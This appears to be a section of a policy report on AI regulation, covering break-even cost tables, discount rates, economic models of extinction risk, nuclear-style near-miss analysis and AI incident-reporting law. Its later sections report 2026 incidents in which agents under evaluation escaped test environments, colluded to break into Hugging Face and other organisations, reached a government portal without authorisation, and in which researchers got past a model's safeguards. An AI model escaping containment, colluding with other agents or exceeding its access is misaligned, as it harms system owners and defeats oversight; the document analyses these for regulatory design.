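A government could pay for the tests instead of exempting small developers from them. Some participants in Renda and colleagues' workshop pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for small firms. Registration and incident reports are also cheap enough to require of developers below the cut-offs.

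### A break-even sum

GovAI's summary of Righetti's work values the added risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at $120 billion a year. A rule that costs $1 billion a year therefore pays for itself if it removes about 0.8% of that risk. If the risk is 100 times smaller, or $1.2 billion a year, the rule has to remove 83% of it to break even.

| Added risk per year | Share to remove if the rule costs $1 billion | Share to remove if it costs $10 billion |
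|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| $12 billion | 8.3% | 83% |
| $1.2 billion | 83% | Cannot pay for itself |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected model safeguards and DNA screening to remove about 90% of the added risk. Even in the bottom row, a rule that achieved this at a cost of $1 billion would just pay for itself, by preventing about $1.08 billion of harm.

The result depends far more on the size of the risk than on the likely cost of the rule. Righetti's 90% range after the AI advance is 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year, about a 250-fold spread. Much of the uncertainty is about how many people would try to make a virus. He estimates that each year about 0.06 per million science and engineering graduates would try, and 0.3 per million biologists with doctorates and laboratory training. If these rates were 100 times lower for every group, the risk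 would also be 100 times lower. The value placed on a life matters much less. GovAI's summary equates $120 billion with about 10,000 expected deaths, or $12 million each, while Righetti's full report equates about $100 billion with 12,000, or roughly $8 million each.

A rule that never changes a release decision removes none of the risk, even though the 0.8% figure is so low that almost any rule might seem worthwhile. The $1 billion also may not include the benefits people lose when a release is late. Before using the table, an official should therefore ask which decisions the rule would change, and add the cost of any delay.

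### Discounting harm to future people

Discounting hardly affects that sum because the epidemic could happen next year, but it matters much more for a loss of skill that does its worst damage decades from now. Harm of *H* dollars in *t* years has a present value of *H* / (1 + *r*)^*t* at a discount rate of *r*. At 7%, $1 billion of harm in 50 years is worth about $34 million today, and at 2% it is worth $372 million. A regulator using the lower rate would pay eleven times as much to prevent the same harm.

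US guidance from 2003 directed agencies to show results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The Biden administration adopted 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration returned to the older guidance in 2025. An agency could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same AI rule within two years solely because the discount rate changed.

Economists often build the rate from three parts:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*.

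Here *ρ* is the discount for time alone, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern used 0.1% for *ρ*, 1 for *η* and about 1.3% for *g*, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus preferred values that give about 5.5% because they fit the returns people earn on investments.

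A practical argument for his approach is that society could leave future people money instead of preventing the harm. At 7%, $34 million invested today would grow to $1 billion in 50 years. But that works only if somebody invests the money and nobody spends it in the meantime, and money can't compensate people who have died.

Another argument for discounting is that future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will mean less to them. A catastrophe could make them poorer instead. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, an *η* of 2 and Stern's *ρ* would give a discount rate of −1.9%, so a future dollar would be worth more than a present one.

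The moral dispute is mostly about *ρ*. If officials discount lives like money, at 7% a year, 29 deaths 50 years from now count about as much as one death today. In 1928, the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to give later enjoyments less weight merely because they are later. Stern's 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity won't survive to experience the harm. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that without some preference for the present, each generation might have to make enormous sacrifices for the many that follow. His reply justifies limiting the sacrifices we ask of people today, but not treating a future death as less bad.

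Officials who can't choose between two discount rates should average the present values, not the rates, as Weitzman argued in 1998. If 7% and 2% are equally likely to be right, $1 billion of harm in 50 years is worth $203 million today, equivalent to a single rate of 3.2%. Over 200 years that single rate falls to about 2.3%, because the harm is worth almost nothing at 7%, so nearly all of the average comes from the lower rate. A law covering slow harms should therefore require results at both a low and a high rate, and a separate count of deaths and irreversible losses before any discounting.

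### Models of growth and extinction

Some economists have compared AI's benefits with its worst risks in a single model. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford imagines a society that may use AI for *T* years and then stop. In his main example, AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% a year but brings a *δ* = 1% chance of extinction each year. Society wants the largest value of

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*),

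which is the chance of surviving multiplied by the wellbeing *u* that consumption *c* provides. It should stop when one more year's growth adds less than the risk takes away. That happens when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* = 10 times a year's consumption. Jones puts the ratio at about six today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need of extra income.

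How quickly it rises depends on how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. The table compares logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, with a version in which each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Wellbeing from each doubling | Yearly extinction risk | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
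|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Halves each time | 1% | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| Either | 2% | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

The model's answer depends on a technical assumption about the value of money. Under one version, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and under another, only one in 25. If the yearly risk is doubled, society should not start using AI at all. The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that safety research cannot lower the risk and that society can stop using AI at any time, and the second assumption may be the least realistic.

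Jones shows in an extension that the answer changes if AI lengthens lives. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and AI would halve it. Someone who discounts future years at 1% would accept up to a 25% chance of immediate extinction in exchange. But that calculation counts only people alive now, so a regulator who gives later generations any weight should accept much less risk.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones models a society that can spend money to reduce the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. In most versions of his model, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year, far more than any estimate of compliance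 costs for frontier developers. However, the result assumes that the spending would reduce the risk, and nobody has shown that safety work on that scale would do so.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, deals with a less extreme danger. A new technology raises productivity in many sectors but might be misused disastrously. Society learns over time whether such a disaster is possible, and sectors that have already adopted the technology may be unable to abandon it. Under these assumptions, adoption should be gradual at first and speed up if no disaster occurs. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. Companies that don't pay for all the damage will adopt the technology too fast. A uniform rule for all sectors helps but usually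 isn't enough.

This model fits the hospital case better than the epidemic case. A health ministry can introduce software in some departments first and make sure the others can still work without it. A frontier model on sale to everyone doesn't spread sector by sector, and society would learn little about the risk from a few years without an epidemic. Waiting is also less valuable if people can discover the problems only by using the technology.

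### The case against delay and the advantage to incumbents

Delay can be very expensive even on modest forecasts of AI's benefits. Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise American output by about 1% over ten years, while Goldman Sachs had forecast a 7% rise in world output over a similar period. In a $30 trillion economy, a steady 1% rise over ten years raises annual output by a further $30 billion each year, and a 7% rise by a further $210 billion. Delaying all AI by one year would cost between $300 billion and $2.1 trillion over the decade. A delay that only postponed the added risk of an epidemic would save about $120 billion.

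A general pause fails that test unless people use the time well. If they spent the year building safeguards that permanently cut the risk by 90%, the benefit would be $108 billion a year, and the pause would pay for itself in about three years under the low growth forecast or about twenty under the high one. Most of the rules under discussion would hold back only particular models, usually for weeks or months, so they would cost much less than a general pause.

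Opponents of regulation also argue that established companies will use the rules to keep out competitors. In 1971 the economist George Stigler made the classic case that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, as Stigler's followers would expect of a market leader. Howell likewise fears that the wrong rules will weaken the incentive to compete, and she prefers rules for specific uses to general ones.

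The record since then fits Stigler's theory only in part. New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and the shutdown requirement in S.B. 1047 was among its most controversial parts. If heavy regulation mainly protected the largest developers, they should have welcomed it. They may still prefer light rules that match what they already do, particularly if a federal law then stops states from requiring more.

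Licensing is the form of regulation most likely to entrench established companies, because a new company has to satisfy the regulator before it earns anything. A rule can also favour one business model by accident. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw their models, for example, would rule out publishing weights for anyone to download but not selling access through the developer's own servers. That might be right for a model that could help start an epidemic, but it would needlessly remove competitors among less capable models. Legislators can reduce the danger of entrenchment by requiring licences only for the most capable models, publishing the tests in advance and giving the regulator a deadline for each decision.

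## Using incidents and near misses to revise the rules

Legislators writing an AI law have to guess at thresholds, probabilities and costs, and some of their guesses will be wrong. Regulators usually correct such mistakes by studying accidents, but a rare catastrophe may not happen for decades, and afterwards it may be too late to correct anything. Regulators can learn sooner from near misses, which are events that could have led to serious harm but did not.

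### Counting near misses in nuclear safety

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake that operators at Three Mile Island made eighteen months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, so it survived. An engineer at the company that built it wanted to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

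In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a programme to find such events and estimate how close each had come to disaster. The method, called precursor analysis, works roughly like this:

1. Analysts search plant reports for events in which a safeguard failed or an accident began.
2. They take the plant's event tree, mark whatever actually failed as failed, and leave the other safeguards at their usual failure rates.
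3. They calculate the probability that the event would have gone on to damage the core.
4. They add up these probabilities and divide by the years of operation.

If *n* near misses occur in *T* years, and near miss *i* had a probability *p*ᵢ of becoming an accident, the estimated accident rate is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *T*.

If there are 20 near misses a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, the expected rate is 0.02 accidents a year, or one every 50 years. A regulator who had only the accident record would need about 150 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low.

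The worst near misses dominate the total. A single event with a one-in-ten chance of becoming an accident adds 0.1, five times as much as the other twenty together. The programme's first results, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979, and Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire accounted for much of the total. The programme estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the rate of core melts in the Reactor Safety Study. An industry institute reviewed the work and argued that the estimate was far too high, so even a good list of near misses did not prevent a large dispute about what they implied.

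### Limits of the method for AI

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escapes its test environment. If monitoring misses it one time in ten, the target's defences fail one time in ten, and the damage becomes catastrophic one time in ten, the near miss had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. Reactor analysts can take such rates from records of pump and valve failures, but for AI agents the rates have to be estimated. The three failures may also share a cause, which would make the chance of catastrophe higher than one in 1,000.

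Reactors also change slowly, while AI developers replace their models every few months. If the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe doubles every year as agents become more capable, the same twenty near misses imply 0.02 expected catastrophes in the first year and 0.16 three years later. An average over the whole period would underestimate the risk at the end.

Partial reporting distorts the estimate too. If developers report only a quarter of comparable near misses, the true figure is 0.08 instead of 0.02. If they then start reporting half, the count doubles even though the danger hasn't increased. Regulators who punish developers for a rising count will therefore get fewer reports. American aviation regulators generally waive the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. That is a sensible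 model for AI incidents that a developer did not cause deliberately.

Some harms produce no near misses that anyone will see. A would-be attacker whose virus fails to grow in a private laboratory will not report the failure, and a slow loss of skill produces no incidents.

### Which incidents developers must report

A reporting duty that applies only after someone is hurt will cover accidents but leave out most near misses. The laws differ considerably on whether harm must occur before a report is required. The table includes the FRONTIER Act as introduced in the US House of Representatives, which is still a bill.

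| Text | What developers must report | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 | Theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | Yes, except for deception | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As amended, closely follows California's list | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours |
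| AI Act and its Code of Practice | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | Yes under the Act's definition, but the Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access to model weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | Only for the catastrophic-risk item | 72 hours |

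The American texts also shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The FRONTIER Act would cover the most near misses. Under the bill, a stolen model counts as an incident even if the thief never uses it, whereas in California the theft counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Members of the public could also report incidents, though the new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review developers' reports but not theirs. The bill does not define "loss of control", however, which could mean anything from an agent that ignores one instruction to a model its developer cannot switch off.

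All the American texts count deception as an incident only if it shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The developer makes that judgement first, so it can decide in good faith that an odd event was harmless and never report it. A rival federal bill would also cover dangerous abilities. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to report, for example, a model that tries to resist shutdown or evidence that a model could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

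### The agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

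On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. An agent also reached Australia's Medicare portal without authorisation.

S.B. 53 was in force throughout, but it required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control only if the attack caused death or injury, and nobody has reported either. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack as deception, because the agents got around its controls, but only if that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. California keeps these reports confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the state received one.

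The attack fits the EU Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach quite well, and signatories have five days to report one. But the AI Act's duties concern models on the EU market, and a developer could argue that they don't extend to a model it is still testing. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. If the FRONTIER Act had been law, its term "loss of control" would probably have covered the attack, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it from 20 July, when it learned of its agents' role.

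That deadline would have fallen a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A shorter deadline would have made little difference, because the delay came before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Regulators who want earlier warnings need to require monitoring that can trace an agent's actions to its developer. Under the American texts, developers report to state or federal officials but don't have to tell the owner of a system that their agent entered it. An Australian agency would have to rely on other laws or the developer's goodwill for notice.

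The attack also shows how much a precursor estimate depends on what counts as one event. Counting each of the 700 agents as a separate near miss, with a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, gives 0.7 expected catastrophes, while counting the whole attack as one near miss with the same chance gives 0.001. Because the agents acted together, analysts should count the attack once, but they should estimate its chance of leading to catastrophe anew rather than reuse the figure for a mistake by one agent.

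These near misses changed decisions, mostly inside the companies. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. After another agent got past its restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The companies chose these pauses themselves and could have made them shorter. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a July column in the Los Angeles Times, complained that Americans were treating the OpenAI incident as something to learn from without any new rules.

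### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the American government showed it could restrict a model within days without any AI law. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

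Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts of it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

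Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, found the same flaws. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If that is right, the method gave an attacker almost no extra help, and withdrawing one model removed almost no risk. But Anthropic ran the tests and had a strong interest in the result. The claim that government researchers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong" also comes from Anthropic.

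The order affected many people outside the dispute. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access, HSF Kramer reports. Rozenshtein points out that restricting foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI then limited the GPT-5.6 launch to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch only in July.

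The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The company also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The Next Web also mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the method, but only anonymous sources support this.

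Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and it is uncertain whether using a model remotely counts as an export. He calls the order "standardless" and wants Congress to create a proper process. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate but argues that it turned a voluntary review of new models into licensing without a statute. It also distrusts the motive, because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Sacks says the government acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to cooperate.

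The order's main merit was its speed. If the method had been as dangerous as Sacks said, waiting for a full risk assessment would have been reckless, and a company can recover from an eighteen-day suspension. But the government published no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed and no test it would have to pass to return. It also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Developers therefore couldn't learn anything from the order about what to do differently, except to stay on good terms with the government.

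The FRONTIER Act would fix part of this. An emergency order would have to describe the danger, the criteria for lifting the order and any corrective action that would remove the risk. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. But except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued. A provisional order could last 45 days, long enough for the whole Fable 5 dispute to have begun and ended.

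The bill is also unclear on whether help from a public model counts as publicly available, which was the point that mattered most in June. Its weapons clause covers only help that is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have argued that the clause did not apply. The government could have replied that the bill's exemption for public information does not count other foundation models as a source. Legislators should settle this in the text, because developers will make the same defence whenever several of them sell similar models.

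### Reviews, sunset clauses and triggers

Scheduled reviews take place even if nobody has noticed a problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in S.B. 53. Reviews are less useful when the technology changes between them. The FRONTIER Act would have officials reconsider its compute threshold every two years, and a developer that releases a model every three months would release eight in that time.

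A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft whose override of state laws on how developers build AI models would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act's own bar on state incident-reporting rules has no expiry date.

Sunset clauses favour whoever benefits if Congress does nothing. If a safeguard against rare catastrophes expires after three years, its opponents can cite three years without a catastrophe as a reason not to renew it, although that is very weak evidence that the safeguard is unnecessary. A sunset clause is better suited to a limit on what states may do, because states dissatisfied with the federal rule could experiment again once the limit expired.

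A pre-agreed trigger is an event that reopens a decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed bodies that assess the largest developers would have seven days to report if new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The developer would then have seven days to explain its response to the assessor, and the Under Secretary would receive that response within 21 days of the report. The Under Secretary could also demand a new assessment after a critical safety incident. Under the EU's Code, a near miss may also be a reason for a developer to update its report on a model.

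These triggers produce documents quickly, but the government could suspend a model only if the catastrophic risk was imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill and promotes outside assessment, wants officials to have more ways of making companies close gaps before a risk becomes imminent. Its criticism is sound, because a near miss is most useful while there is still time to repair the safeguard that failed.

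Precursor analysis could provide a better trigger for review. Suppose a regulator estimates the probability that each of a developer's near misses would have led to severe harm, adds up these probabilities over twelve months, and requires an outside review before further releases once the total reaches 0.01. Ten events at one in 1,000 would reach that level, and so would a single event at one in 100. A trigger based on the number of incidents would give the single event little weight. Someone other than the developer should assign the probabilities.

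### Continual risk estimation

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose replacing occasional reviews with software that monitors an AI system at work and continually updates an estimate of its risk. They define risk as expected harm and divide it among the system's data, hardware and models. An organisation sets an acceptable limit, or risk budget, for each source.

The software repeatedly predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the actual behaviour differs from the prediction, works out which source might explain the difference, and updates its estimates. To bring the risk back towards the acceptable level, it can then change which data, hardware or models the system uses.

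As a simplified example, suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has developed a dangerous fault, and a certain odd behaviour is twenty times as likely in a model with the fault as in one without it. Seeing the behaviour once raises the probability of a fault to about 17%, and a second, independent instance raises it to about 80%. The regulator could act before an accident, or even before a near miss that a person would recognise.

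Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that CENTRY cannot directly observe the probability or severity of harm. It infers the state of the three sources from behaviour, and its mathematical guarantees depend on stated assumptions. The basic version also has no separate categories for human oversight, outside tools or interactions between AI systems, all of which were involved in the Hugging Face attack, though users could add these categories. The method suits frequent, moderate harms better than catastrophes, because the software will have nothing unusual to detect in a model that behaves normally until someone misuses it.

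False alarms would also be a burden. If a monitor raised one false alarm every 10,000 hours and a company ran 1,000 copies of the system around the clock, staff would face more than two false alarms a day and might soon start ignoring the alarms.

### When the first serious event is irreversible

If a certain kind of failure turns into a catastrophe with probability *p*, an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* near misses come before the first catastrophe. If *p* is one in 1,000, regulators can expect 999 of these warnings. If *p* is one in two, they can expect only one, and half the time they will get none. Regulators therefore get fewer warnings when the safeguards that keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe are weaker, which is when they need warnings most.

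A review after the first catastrophe still helps if society can recover. Three Mile Island led to better training and control rooms at other reactors. But a revised rule cannot undo an epidemic, and if people have permanently lost control of AI systems, regulators may be unable to revise the rules at all. A scheduled review may come too late, a sunset clause may remove the safeguard before the catastrophe, and a trigger based on incidents cannot prompt a review in time if no smaller incident comes first. CENTRY could help only if the system behaved oddly beforehand and someone could still stop it.

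For irreversible harms, the trigger has to be something regulators can observe before any failure, such as a model passing a capability test, and they have to decide beforehand what happens when it is met. Regulators can still learn from incidents that a safeguard is weaker than they thought, as they did from the agents' escapes in 2026, which is a reason to set the trigger lower.
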